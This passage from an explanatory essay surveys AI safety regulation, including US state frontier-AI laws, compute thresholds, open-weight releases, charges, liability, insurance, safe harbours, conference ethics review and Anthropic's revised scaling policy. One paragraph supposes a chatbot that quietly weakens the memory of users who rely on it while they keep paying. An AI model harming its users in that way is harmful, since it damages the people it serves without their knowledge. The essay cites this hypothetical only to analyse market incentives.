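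New York and Illinois have followed California's model. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the Illinois law closely matches the definitions, thresholds and structure of SB 53 and New York's amended RAISE Act. The main addition in Illinois is a yearly audit by an independent third party. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe this requirement as a significant step beyond the other two laws, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026) confirms that neither has an equivalent.

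The table compares the duties of large developers. The New York deadline for reporting incidents comes from Governor Kathy Hochul's December 2025 announcement of the law, and the registration date comes from an October 2026 report by WXXI News. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists the framework, reports and audits among the duties in the bill that the Illinois legislature passed. The 72-hour deadline and the filing duty come from an earlier version, the engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

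| Duty | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a report on each new frontier model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Register or file a statement with the state | No | From November 2026 | From January 2027 |
| Pay for a yearly independent audit | No | No | From January 2028 |
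| Law takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |

Under the engrossed text of the Illinois bill, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. This duty is a little like licensing but closer to registration, because the developer only has to supply the required information and pay a fee. It does not have to persuade anyone that the model is safe.

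### Leashes and guardrails

Neither the EU's duties for advanced models nor the three state laws tell developers which safeguards to install. Coglianese and Crum argue in *Leashes, not guardrails* (2025) that this is usually the right way to regulate AI. They contrast "guardrails", which are fixed rules that prescribe a design or a result, with "leashes", which are management-based rules that give AI room to operate as long as people at the company keep control of it.

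They argue that a regulator can write a fixed rule only when similar products cause similar problems for reasons it understands. AI systems differ in their purpose, structure and training data, and they keep changing, so a regulator who prescribes their design will forbid some useful systems and miss some harmful ones. In their view, because developers know more about their own systems, the law should make them look for risks, deal with what they find and keep records that an outsider can check. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three state laws, similarly calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can.

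Coglianese and Crum support this with evidence from other fields. Toxic air pollution fell in US states that required factories to plan how to prevent it, and foodborne illness fell after the government required food producers to identify and control their own hazards. These results show that planning duties can change what companies do, though they are less reassuring about catastrophic AI risk. A factory can measure its pollution every year to see whether its plan is working, but a developer whose model has never contributed to a biological attack can't tell whether that is due to its plan or to luck.

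Their AI example is more speculative. In 2018 a self-driving test car killed a woman in Arizona. Its software detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but failed to work out what she was, and the human driver was distracted. Coglianese and Crum suggest that an outside reviewer of the company's safety plan might have asked for more testing at night. This is plausible, but a design standard requiring the car to brake for any unidentified object in its path might also have saved her.

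A company left to manage its own risks may set itself easy targets. Suppose two developers each test a new model and find that it raises untrained people's success rate at a dangerous laboratory task from 5% to 25%. One developer's framework requires a filter if the rate exceeds 20%, and the other's only if it exceeds 50%. SB 53 then requires only the stricter developer to install the filter, though the models are equally dangerous. Only the stricter developer would break its promise by leaving the filter out, so its lawyers may well advise it to promise less next time. SB 53 lets a developer weaken its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

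Publishing the two thresholds gives some protection, because journalists and rival companies can compare them. The laxer developer could still pass an audit. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois audit as independent verification, where earlier laws relied on the developers' own documents. But the engrossed text requires the auditor only to check whether the developer has complied with the law and to assess its internal controls, not to judge whether the developer's threshold is sensible.

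Coglianese and Crum recognize part of the problem when they warn that companies may just "go through the motions", and they want regulators or other outsiders to audit them. Where a system's design or training has caused trouble before, they would also allow stronger leashes, such as requiring the company to get the regulator's approval for its plan. Requiring approval would deal with the 50% threshold only if the regulator knew enough to reject it, but the argument for leashes starts from the regulator's lack of knowledge.

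They don't reject all fixed rules either. They say a law might reasonably require a chatbot to give crisis hotline details when a user asks how to harm themselves. They also accept that AI-assisted brakes should pass the same test as other brakes. In both cases the regulator knows the danger and can specify a good response.

This suggests choosing the kind of rule according to why the developer is reluctant. A management-based rule suits a developer who would fix a problem but hasn't noticed it, like Ted with his biased CV-screening system. It does little to influence a developer that knows about a risk and profits from ignoring it. If the danger is well understood and a safeguard works, a design or performance standard is better because it takes the choice away from the developer. The biological-weapons filter is a good candidate for such a standard, though the government would have to keep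 the standard up to date.

### What compute thresholds miss

Any rule aimed at dangerous models needs a way to identify them, preferably before release. SB 53 uses the number of operations performed in training, often called "compute". This measure is useful because developers can estimate it before training begins, it doesn't require agreement on a test of danger, and models trained with more compute have generally been more capable.

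But the line is arbitrary for models close to it, because it can separate two that would be almost equally capable. By a common rule of thumb, training a language model takes six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a word fragment) in the training text. A model with one trillion parameters therefore uses 9.6 × 10^25 operations if it trains on 16 trillion tokens, just below California's threshold, and 1.02 × 10^26 if it trains on 17 trillion, just above it.

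Compute thresholds become less accurate as training methods improve. If developers halve the compute needed for a given ability each year, a model that takes 3 × 10^26 operations to train in 2026 will take 7.5 × 10^25 in 2028. It would then fall below SB 53's threshold but be just as dangerous. Distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, has a similar effect. SB 53 counts the compute used for a model's original training and later modifications, but its definition does not mention the compute used for the model that produced the training data.

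SB 53 also leaves a gap for specialised models, because it covers only those designed for "generality of output". A model trained purely on genetic sequences might be more useful to a weapon maker than any chatbot, yet the law could exclude it however much compute it used. The threshold is also too broad, since a huge model good only at writing and conversation would face the same duties as one good at virology.

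The revenue threshold also misclassifies some developers. A start-up with $5 billion from investors but only $100 million in sales is not a "large" developer. The California Legislature chose to spare smaller companies behind the frontier, but it acknowledged in the law's findings that their models may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, which may then require further legislation.

The EU has a more flexible test. As adopted in 2024, the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure. The provider can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold. This can correct mistakes in both directions, but it requires someone to examine the individual model, which a simple threshold is largely meant to avoid.

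### Models that nobody can recall

Many safety rules rely on a company being able to repair or withdraw a bad product. An AI developer that runs its model on its own computers can do this within hours. A developer that has published the model's weights (the numbers adjusted during training) cannot, because an order to withdraw the model would not delete any copies that others had already downloaded.

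Published weights can also make a design standard pointless. Suppose the university group follows a rule to add the biological-weapons filter to its model. The filter is a separate program, so anyone who downloads both can run the model without it. Removing dangerous material from the training data gives better protection, because the user would have to put the missing knowledge back.

Under the EU's ban on sexual deepfakes, a provider must take corrective measures when people get round its system's safeguards. The recitals require only measures that are reasonable given how the provider distributed the system, and they mention open-source releases. The European Parliament and Council had little choice if they wanted such releases to remain possible, since providers can't recall files from strangers' computers. However, this allowance gives providers an incentive to give up control of their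 systems, because they then have to do less about later misuse.

The provider's responsibility then depends largely on what counts as a "significant technical modification". If a hobbyist can remove a model's refusals in an afternoon with free software, a strict regulator might call the modification minor and hold the provider responsible for what follows, while a lenient one might call it significant and not hold the provider responsible. The Commission is taking comments on draft guidelines about the ban until January 8, 2027, and the final version could settle the question.

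SB 53 treats publishing a model's weights as a release, because its definition includes making a model available for others to use, modify or copy. A large developer must therefore publish its risk assessments by the time it publishes the weights. However, the law doesn't explicitly require the assessments to cover what users could do after removing the safeguards, which is the most important risk to assess when the weights are public. A licensing rule could require that assessment before release. Even then, a model that passed could become dangerous later if someone found a better way to modify it, and the developer couldn't take it back.

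## Rewards and charges that make designs more or less attractive

A licensing regulator has to decide whether each model is safe enough to release. With a reward or charge, the developer makes that decision and the government only has to set the amount, but the right amount depends on how much harm a safeguard prevents.

### Charging for harm

A Pigouvian tax is a charge equal to the harm an act does to other people. The $99 million charge for leaving out the biological-weapons filter was an example.

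That charge made the $50 million filter the cheaper choice, assuming that leaving it out added a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $1 trillion attack. If the added chance is only 1 in 50,000, the charge falls to $19.8 million, and the developer pays it and leaves the filter out. On these figures that is the better result, because the filter would cost $50 million and prevent an expected loss of $20 million, so requiring it would waste $30 million.

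A charge can also sort developers by how much the filter would cost them. Suppose ten developers each pose the larger risk. Six can install the filter for $50 million each, but the other four have unusual models and would need to spend $200 million each. Requiring the filter would cost the ten developers $1.1 billion. Under a $99 million charge, the six install the filter and the other four pay the charge. Compared with the requirement, this saves $800 million in filter costs and adds $400 million in expected harm, and the government doesn't need to find out which developers have the unusual models.

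However, the four unfiltered models together leave about a 1 in 2,500 chance of a $1 trillion attack. Many people would pay more than the expected loss to avoid a disaster of that size, just as homeowners pay more for fire insurance than they expect to claim. A government that shares this attitude should set the charge above the expected harm.

### When a charge beats a rule

Often the question is how much safety work a developer should do, such as how many hours it should test a model before release. A government could require a set number of hours, or it could charge the developer for each hour it falls short of a high target. If the government knew the developer's costs, it could get the same result either way. In 1974 the economist Martin Weitzman worked out which method does better when the government doesn't know those costs.

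His answer depends on two slopes. The marginal cost is the cost of one more unit of testing, and its slope *C''* measures how quickly that cost rises as the developer does more. The marginal benefit is what one more unit is worth to society. Its slope *B''* is negative if early tests find the worst faults and later ones find less. If *σ*² is the variance of the part of marginal cost that the government can't predict, the expected advantage of a charge over a rule is

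*σ*²(*B''* + *C''*) / (2*C''*²).

With *σ*² = 1, *C''* = 1 and *B''* = −3, this equals −1, so the rule wins.

To see why, suppose one unit of testing is 1,000 hours. The government expects 10 units to be the right amount, because one more would cost $5 million and be worth $5 million. It can require 10 units, or charge the developer $5 million for each unit short of 20. Testing then turns out to cost $1 million more per unit than expected, which lowers the ideal amount to 9.75 units. The developer still does 10 units under the rule, but stops at 9 under the charge because paying is then cheaper than more testing. The rule wastes $125,000 by requiring 0.25 units too many, while the charge loses $1.125 million by producing 0.75 units too few. The rule is therefore $1 million better, as the formula predicts. If testing instead costs $1 million less per unit than expected, the rule produces too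 little testing and the charge too much, but the rule is still better by $1 million.

If the marginal benefit is flatter, with *B''* = −0.5, the charge is better than the rule by $250,000. A charge lets the developer test less when testing is expensive, which is sensible if each hour of testing is worth about the same but dangerous if a small shortfall does great damage. A flat marginal cost also favours the rule, because a small surprise in cost then makes a developer facing a charge change its testing a great deal.

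This suggests using rules for catastrophic risks if there is a threshold. Suppose a model is safe only when testers have found nearly every way to get weapons advice from it. Testing is then extremely valuable just before that point and adds almost nothing after it, so the marginal benefit curve is steep. But a harm can be enormous without making the curve steep. If each hour of testing reduces the chance of a $1 trillion attack by the same amount, the curve is high but flat, and the formula favours a charge, though a very large one.

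The formula is hard to apply to AI because a regulator would struggle to estimate either slope. It also assumes that surprises in cost are unrelated to surprises in benefit. For AI the two may well rise together, since a model that behaves unpredictably takes longer to test and is more dangerous if nobody tests it. A charge would then lead developers to test less just when testing matters most, which strengthens the case for a rule. The comparison also assumes that developers obey the rule and pay the charge in full.

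AI also crosses borders. Weitzman (2019), in *Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions*, found that a jurisdiction whose pollution rules affect others should still choose between prices and quantities by comparing the slopes of its own marginal cost and marginal benefit curves, if uncertainties are independent across jurisdictions. That condition is doubtful for AI, because developers sell the same models in many countries and an unexpected fault would raise testing costs in all of them at once.

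### When developers and regulators disagree

Charges have a different problem when the developer and the regulator disagree about the risk. In the preprint *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) model a developer that is more optimistic than the regulator about harm to other people. The developer can sell a new system to everyone at once or try it on a limited group first. The trial may reveal how harmful the system is, and the developer can then expand sales or withdraw it.

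A regulator could charge the developer for whatever harm occurs. If the two agree about the risk, this charge leads the developer to make the best choices about both the trial and the release. If the developer thinks the risk is lower than the regulator does, it expects a smaller charge and releases too readily. A developer that is certain its system is harmless ignores the charge.

The regulator could instead charge in advance for the harm that it expects. The developer can't dismiss this charge, but it may still run a trial of the wrong size. An optimistic developer expects good results that will allow a profitable full release, so it overvalues the trial and enrols too many people. The regulator could correct for this if it knew what the developer believed. But the corrected charge is lower for pessimists, so developers have a reason to feign pessimism when asked. The regulator must therefore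 set one rate for developers with different beliefs, and many of them will run trials that are too large or too small.

The model's solution is to regulate in two stages. The regulator first decides whether to allow full release or limit the system to a trial with a maximum number of users. After the trial, it approves the system or orders the developer to withdraw it. This gives the best result even if the regulator doesn't know what the developer believes.

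Despite this result, charges can work in some cases. In the model, a simple charge works perfectly once the trial is over, because the regulator can charge nothing for a good system and take all the revenue from a bad one. A charge can also set the size of the trial if it confiscates the revenue of any developer that departs from the right number of users, though that is close to a rule with a fine. A fixed charge for leaving out the filter also works on an optimist, as explained earlier.

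Guerreiro and colleagues also judge the outcome by the regulator's beliefs, so if the optimistic developer is right, their "best" policy delays a useful product. They assume that a trial on users can reveal the danger. A trial with 10,000 ordinary users would probably include nobody who wanted to build a biological weapon, so the regulator would learn more from experts who looked for ways to misuse the model.

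A regulator must also be able to reverse the release, which it can't do once a developer has published an AI system's weights. In that case, the policy in the model is simpler, and the regulator should allow the release if it expects the benefits to exceed the harm and forbid it otherwise.

### Liability and insurance

Liability is the most familiar way to charge for harm after it happens. *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of a bill on AI certification, explains that people in California must generally pay for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care. The threat of a lawsuit gives a developer a reason to look for faults that a regulator wouldn't know about, and the government doesn't have to estimate the risk in advance.

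Guerreiro and colleagues conclude that liability works well when developers know much more than regulators, both largely agree about the risk, and courts can make developers pay. They think the United States' reliance on lawsuits makes sense under those conditions, while the European Union's bans and supervised trials are better suited to serious disagreement about the risk.

Liability would be hard to apply to a biological attack, because the victims would have to show which model helped the attacker and that the attacker could not have succeeded using a textbook instead. If victims could prove both in one case out of three, the developer's expected damages for leaving out the filter would fall from $100 million to about $33 million, and the developer would save money by leaving it out. Liability also cannot make a developer pay more than it has.

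Insurance can replace an uncertain future bill with a premium due now. Suppose the law requires every developer to buy insurance, and an insurer estimates that the filter would reduce its expected payouts by $80 million. The insurer could offer a developer with the filter a discount of up to that amount. Even a developer that didn't believe in the danger would install the filter if the discount were more than $50 million. The insurer's estimate of the risk would then matter more than the developer's, which would solve much of the problem of developers' optimism.

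The insurance would probably have to be compulsory, because optimistic developers would consider it overpriced and not buy it. The insurer would also need to check that the filter was installed and working. If it couldn't, it would have to charge careful and careless developers the same premium, and insurance would make developers less careful because the insurer would pay for the damage.

Insurance discounts may not work for catastrophes too large to insure in full. If the insurer covers only the first $10 billion of damage, a 1 in 10,000 chance of an attack costs it $1 million on average, so it has no reason to offer a discount of much more than $1 million for a filter that costs $50 million. Insurance is more promising for frequent, moderate harms, such as a medical chatbot's mistakes about doses, because the insurer can learn from past claims and afford to pay new ones. Even for these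 harms, developers may have trouble finding cover. Guerreiro and colleagues report that major insurers have been trying to exclude AI liabilities from corporate policies, which they see as a sign of uncertainty and disagreement about the risks.

### Subsidies, prizes and purchasing

A subsidy can be expensive because the government also pays developers that need no persuading. Suppose that six out of ten developers would install the filter anyway, and a subsidy of $60 million per developer persuades the other four. The government spends $600 million to get four more filters, or $150 million each. A $60 million charge on each developer without the filter would have persuaded the same four, and the government would have paid only for checking. The subsidy also makes it more profitable to release a filtered model, so it may bring new models to market with risks the filter doesn't address.

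But a subsidy can help developers that a charge would ruin. The university group that gives its models away has no sales revenue to pay a $60 million charge, which might end its work. If its models are useful, a grant to pay for the filter would be better for society, at least while the group keeps the models on its own computers so that users can't remove the filter.

A prize is better suited to getting a safeguard invented than to getting developers to install it. A government might offer $200 million for the first filter that blocks 99.9% of dangerous requests in a secret test, provided the winner lets everyone use it. A team with a 30% chance of winning could reasonably spend up to $60 million on the attempt. The government wouldn't have to choose the most promising method in advance, and it would pay nothing if nobody succeeded. However, teams would have a reason to hide their progress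 from one another, and the winning filter might pass the test but still be poor at stopping real attackers.

A purchasing preference rewards safety with sales. Suppose a government spends $1 billion a year on a developer's models, and the developer keeps 10% as profit. If the government threatens to buy only from developers that install the filter, the developer would lose $100 million a year by refusing, so it installs the filter. If the government spends only $300 million, the developer would lose $30 million and might prefer to give up the contract. A developer could also install the filter only in the version it sells to the government. The government can prevent this by requiring the filter in all the developer's models, but it then needs to check all of them.

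Private customers are a less reliable source of pressure, even when they are the ones at risk. Guerreiro and colleagues consider AI systems that harm their users in ways the users overlook, such as a chatbot that weakens the memory of people who rely on it. In the model, these users pay as much as they would for a harmless product, so the developer loses no sales by harming them. The developer then has even less reason to be careful than when the harm extends beyond its users, because it may bear a little of that wider harm itself.

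### Safe harbours and California's SB 813

A safe harbour is legal protection for those who meet a stated standard. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes one for AI developers. The government would authorise private bodies to certify developers that meet a heightened standard of care. Developers could opt in, and those certified would be protected from tort claims (civil claims for injury or damage) when customers misused their models. Ball wants several private bodies to compete because he doubts that a single government regulator could adapt fast enough. He would keep other forms of liability, such as those under civil-rights and consumer-protection law.

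Protecting certified developers from claims could get a developer to install a safeguard when liability alone would not. Suppose a $50 million filter would reduce the claims a developer expects to pay from $60 million to $20 million. Under liability alone, the filter saves the developer $40 million, which is less than it costs. If certification requires the filter and removes all the claims, the developer saves $60 million and installs the filter as long as certification costs less than $10 million.

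Protecting certified developers from liability also removes their reason to do more than the standard requires. A developer that still had to pay the remaining $20 million in claims would gain by spending $5 million on an improvement that halved them. A certified developer would gain nothing from the improvement, and the victims would bear the loss. A safe harbour therefore needs a demanding standard that certifiers keep up to date. It also does little to attract optimistic developers. A developer that puts the chance of an attack at one in a billion expects almost no claims, so it would not pay much for protection from them.

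California considered a version of this idea in SB 813, a bill by state senator Jerry McNerney. Its sponsor was Fathom, an organisation that hoped to become a certifier itself. Ball was a fellow there when he published his proposal. The March 2025 version of the bill would have made certification a defence against claims for personal injury or property damage, unless the defendant's misconduct was intentional. It went further than Ball's proposal by covering harm from faulty systems as well as misuse, and by protecting companies that used a certified system as well as its developer.

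The Senate Judiciary Committee thought this protection would make people less careful. In its example, a company notices serious safety problems in certified self-driving software but puts the cars on the road anyway. One kills a pedestrian, and the family can't successfully sue the company or the developer. The committee also feared that certifiers would lower their standards to win clients. McNerney agreed to replace the defence with a rebuttable presumption of due care. A court would have assumed that the developer of a certified system had been careful, but the victim could have offered evidence against this.

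CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), a record of the bill's successive versions, shows that the presumption also disappeared when a plan for a state commission replaced the original scheme. That plan was in the January 5, 2026 version, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026). By July, the commission was to write two levels of standards, one for compliance with the law and a higher one for advanced safety, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). Amendments on August 24 then removed the commission and the state standards, a change that the software trade group BSA welcomed.

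Governor Gavin Newsom signed a pared-down SB 813 on September 9, 2026. The final text, which appears in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), contains no safe harbour. It requires California's Government Operations Agency to set criteria by January 1, 2028 for recognising expert auditors as "independent verification organizations". Developers do not have to hire one, and Sen. Jerry McNerney's office calls the framework voluntary in *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*.

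If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit under a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". A developer can therefore use a good audit as evidence of care, but a victim can still win. The Consumer Attorneys of California said in 2025 that courts could already do something close to this. Developers still have a reason to go beyond the standard, but the law gives them only a weak reason to seek an audit. The other possible reward is the trust of customers and government buyers, which the Senate Judiciary Committee suggested for the original bill.

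The law also deals with part of the conflict of interest that worried the committee. An auditor may take a fee from the company it assesses, but the fee can't depend on the result. This prevents a company from paying more for a favourable report, though the auditor may still hope that one will bring the company back next year.

### Rewards and punishments among rivals

Developers can also reward and punish one another. Han and colleagues added these options to the race model described earlier, in which unsafe teams move faster but risk losing everything. A safe team can punish an unsafe rival by slowing it down, for example by reporting it to the authorities or refusing to work with it. It can also reward a safe rival by speeding it up, perhaps by sharing knowledge or staff. Either action also slows the team that takes it. The model has no regulator, so the results apply to pressure from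 peers, which may differ from government fines and subsidies.

Punishment can work even when the punisher loses as much speed as the rival. In the earlier example of a short race, with an unsafe speed of 1.5, safety spread without help only if the probability of disaster was above about 0.78. If punishers give up 0.75 of their own speed to slow an unsafe rival by 0.75, the model's payoffs lower this threshold to about 0.67. If each loses 1.5, the threshold falls to 0.33, which is also the point above which safe teams do better as a group than unsafe ones. At this strength, neither team can finish when a punisher meets an unsafe team, so the unsafe team loses the prize it would have won. Punishers who meet one another race normally.

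Rewards help against unsafe teams only when they add more speed to the rival than the giver loses. Suppose a team gives up 1.5 of its speed to add 3 to a safe rival's. Two teams that reward each other each gain a net 1.5, and the boundary for rewarding teams to spread against unsafe ones falls from 0.78 to about 0.44. But a safe team that accepts rewards and never gives them does better than one that gives them. Rewarding teams therefore remain rare, though they help by displacing unsafe teams before safe teams that give no rewards replace them.

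In the middle region, unsafe teams spread although everyone would do better if all were safe. Han and colleagues found that punishment there usually reduces unsafe conduct at least as much as rewards do. Rewards do better only when they are costly but have a much larger effect, as in the example above.

Punishment can also go too far. If a punisher gives up only 0.1 of its speed to take 1 from an unsafe rival, the punisher moves at 0.9 and the rival at 0.5, so the punisher wins. Safe behaviour can then spread even where the risk is so low that the teams would be better off racing ahead, which Han and colleagues call over-regulation. Rewards avoid this in their model because safe teams that give no rewards replace those that do, and unsafe teams then replace the safe teams that give no rewards.

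They therefore suggest rewards when nobody yet knows how risky a technology is, and punishment when the risk is clearly high, as with new aircraft or medical products. The advice about rewards is less convincing for biological weapons. The model leaves out people outside the race, so regulation that counts as excessive in the model could be a sensible way to protect them. If the risk to them might be large, uncertainty about it could be a reason to use punishment instead.

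The model also assumes that only safe teams punish and that they punish only unsafe conduct. A real company could accuse a careful rival of recklessness just to slow it down. A regulator with no stake in the race would have less reason to do this, and its penalties wouldn't slow the safe teams. Rewards between rivals also pose a legal problem, because companies that share safety information directly risk breaking antitrust law. Ball suggests that a government or private governance body could act as an intermediary.

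## Policies set by funders, conferences, customers and the developers themselves

Private parties other than rivals can also put pressure on a developer. Funders control money, conferences control publication, cloud providers control computing power, customers control contracts and employers control jobs. None has the powers of a state, but each can make a rule and refuse to deal with anyone who breaks it.

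The strength of that threat depends on the developer's alternatives. Suppose a cloud provider requires every company that trains models on its computers to install the $50 million biological-weapons filter. A developer will install it if switching providers would cost $80 million, but will switch if that would cost only $20 million. The threat also ends once a funder has paid a grant or a conference has rejected a paper, because neither has anything left to withhold until the researchers apply or submit again.

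A contract can last longer, because the customer can sue to enforce it. A hospital could require independent tests of each new version of a diagnostic system and claim damages if the developer skipped one. However, customers mostly bargain to protect themselves, not strangers.

### Funders and conferences

The US National Science Foundation judges research proposals on two criteria, "intellectual merit" and "broader impacts". *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) points out that funders' criteria tend to cover only benefits to the public, so applicants have little incentive to mention harms. A team proposing a model for designing vaccines could score well on public benefit without discussing whether the model could also design viruses.

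In 2020 NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, required authors to add a statement on their work's broader impact. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021) reports that the statement did not count towards the page limit and that the conference gave little official guidance on how to write one. *AI Ethics Statements* (2021) collected and analysed all 1,898 statements, but such a collection cannot show whether authors changed their research.

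Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, looked for actual changes in papers that reviewers had flagged for ethics review at ICLR, another leading AI conference. They found 2,498 flagged submissions, of which 1,857 were rejected or withdrawn. They traced 446 of these to later public versions and compared each one with the original.

In 217 cases, the authors made no visible change in response to the concern. In another 153, they mainly changed how they discussed it. Only 76 teams, or 17%, changed their methods or procedures, for example by removing identifying details from data, obtaining consent or adding safety tests. The researchers also read the full review histories of 25 papers and found that authors often made partial concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then left those concessions out of the later version.

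The 17% figure could understate the effect of flags. The study leaves out papers that ICLR accepted and projects that authors abandoned because of a flag. The figure could also overstate the effect, since some of the 76 teams might have changed their methods anyway. An unchanged paper also isn't necessarily a bad one, since in most of the 25 histories only one of the three to five reviewers raised the ethical concern, and several authors disputed it.

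Nishi and colleagues recommend that authors confidentially disclose earlier ethics flags when they resubmit, so that an independent ethics reviewer at the next conference can check the concern. They also want ethics review to start earlier, because authors have usually collected their data and run their experiments by the time a reviewer sees the full paper.

Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, describe Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review, which researchers must complete before one of the university's AI funding programmes releases their grant. Applicants describe the risks their project poses to society and how its design will reduce them. At least two members of an academic panel, from different fields, comment on each proposal, and the panel may ask for a further response. It can recommend against funding, but the programme makes the final decision. Early applicants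 tended to name a risk and then argue that it was unlikely, so the organisers began to require a plan for reducing it.

In its first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals, asked for further work on 16 and eventually supported them all. The panel asked a team building AI tutors whether the tutors would replace teachers, and the team promised to design the system for classrooms with a teacher present. Another team, building stress sensors for workplaces, promised only to explain its privacy protections in every paper.

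In a survey of researchers with smaller grants, 58% of respondents said the review had influenced their project's design. Researchers from 12 of the 35 projects did not reply, and if the review influenced none of those projects, the share would be about 38%. Bernstein and colleagues had no record of the researchers' attitudes before the review, and a few participants had chosen the programme because of the review.

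Stanford's 58% comes from researchers judging their own work and ICLR's 17% from outsiders comparing manuscripts, so the two figures aren't comparable. An advantage of Stanford's method is that the panel sees a project before the main design decisions are made. The panel also planned to look again each year, when the researchers report on their grant. But it can't demand more than the grant is worth. A team might redesign a study to keep a $100,000 grant, but it wouldn't spend $50 million on a filter.

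### Safety policies that a company can rewrite

The companies that build the most capable models don't depend on research grants, but many have written their own safety policies. Anthropic published the first, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI.

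A company can use its power as an employer to make staff follow such a policy, but it is less obvious what binds the company itself. Outside pressure is part of the answer. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of empirical studies, reports that existing and expected regulation gives companies a strong reason to invest in responsible AI. Staff cite the regulatory risk to persuade managers, which works especially well in companies with an established compliance department.

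The company can also make its policy harder to change. Under version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer" propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting a trust that helps oversee the company. Anthropic must publish each new version by the day it takes effect. Staff can report suspected breaches anonymously, and about once a year an outside reviewer checks whether the company has followed its main procedures. Anthropic can still abandon a promise openly under these rules, though it would be hard to do so in secret.

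The previous version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) was "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, drops this pledge and the pause it implied.

Its main reason is the race between developers. If one company pauses while others continue, Anthropic argues, the companies with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons:

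- It often could not tell whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before they ended.
- Governments had moved slowly, and the political climate had turned against regulation.
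- One company might be unable to build the strongest safeguards alone. The research organisation RAND describes its highest standard for protecting model weights as "currently not possible".

Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave companies a reason to deny that a model had crossed a threshold, because a company that admitted it might have to pause.

Anthropic still promises to keep its protections against chemical and biological weapons, which include filters like the one in the running example. It will also publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and a "roadmap" of safety goals that are "not hard commitments".

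In the new version, Anthropic also promises to delay highly capable models in two situations. If it has a clear lead, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has the lead. If all its competitors at that level can make strong safety arguments, it will delay until it matches them.

A willing player in an assurance game would make the second promise, since it prefers to be safe if the others are. But Anthropic requires strong evidence about every such competitor. If each company made the same promise and waited for evidence about the rest, they could all keep racing. The promise would mean more if outside evaluators could supply that evidence.

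Williams and Freund object that dropping the pledge makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They argue that a pause would have been a credible warning to governments, whereas a report in which the company admits a danger and defends the release will attract less attention. They worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. They also argue that if the problem is that no company can act alone, Anthropic should push harder for regulation. Finally, they say the company will effectively be "grading its own homework", because the policy requires outside review of the risk reports only in narrow circumstances.

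Some people also felt misled, because Anthropic had let them think the pledge was firm. But from its second version, the policy had an escape clause that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was about to cross one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent protection. Williams and Freund had already doubted that the company would ever pause, and on balance they prefer an honest policy to a promise it wouldn't keep.

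That is a reasonable defence of the new policy, but it implies that the old one did not bind the company when it mattered most. A promise like this seems to hold while keeping it does the company less harm than dropping it. Anthropic says the old policy pushed it to build better filters and that it could do so at reasonable cost, and it has kept that promise.

The developer in the running example would face a similar choice. Suppose it has promised to install the $50 million filter and to pause if a model is too dangerous. A six-month pause on a model that earns $2 billion a year would cost it about $1 billion. If breaking either promise would cost it $200 million in lost trust and business, it would install the filter but not pause.

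Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four updates between April 2 and July 8. Revisions can improve a policy, but frequent ones make it harder for a rival or a government to rely on what the company will do next year. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), which assesses several AI governance systems, rates the leading laboratories' voluntary commitments as "failing" on accountability and notes that companies revise them unilaterally.

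### How well companies have kept their promises

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, such as testing their models for dangerous abilities and protecting the weights from theft. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned these commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions about each company. They looked for evidence in what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers answered every question separately and agreed on 76% of the answers, and the whole team settled the rest.

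The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80%, and Apple, which had signed only in July 2024, scored lowest at 13%. Companies did especially badly on protecting model weights. The paper gives the average for that commitment as 17% in one place and 23% in another, apparently because it gives Palantir zero in one set of results and full marks in the other.

A zero means that the researchers found too little public evidence that a company had kept its promise. The company may still have kept it, since seven of the eight commitments did not require companies to publish anything, and a company that protects its model weights well may have good reason to keep the details secret.

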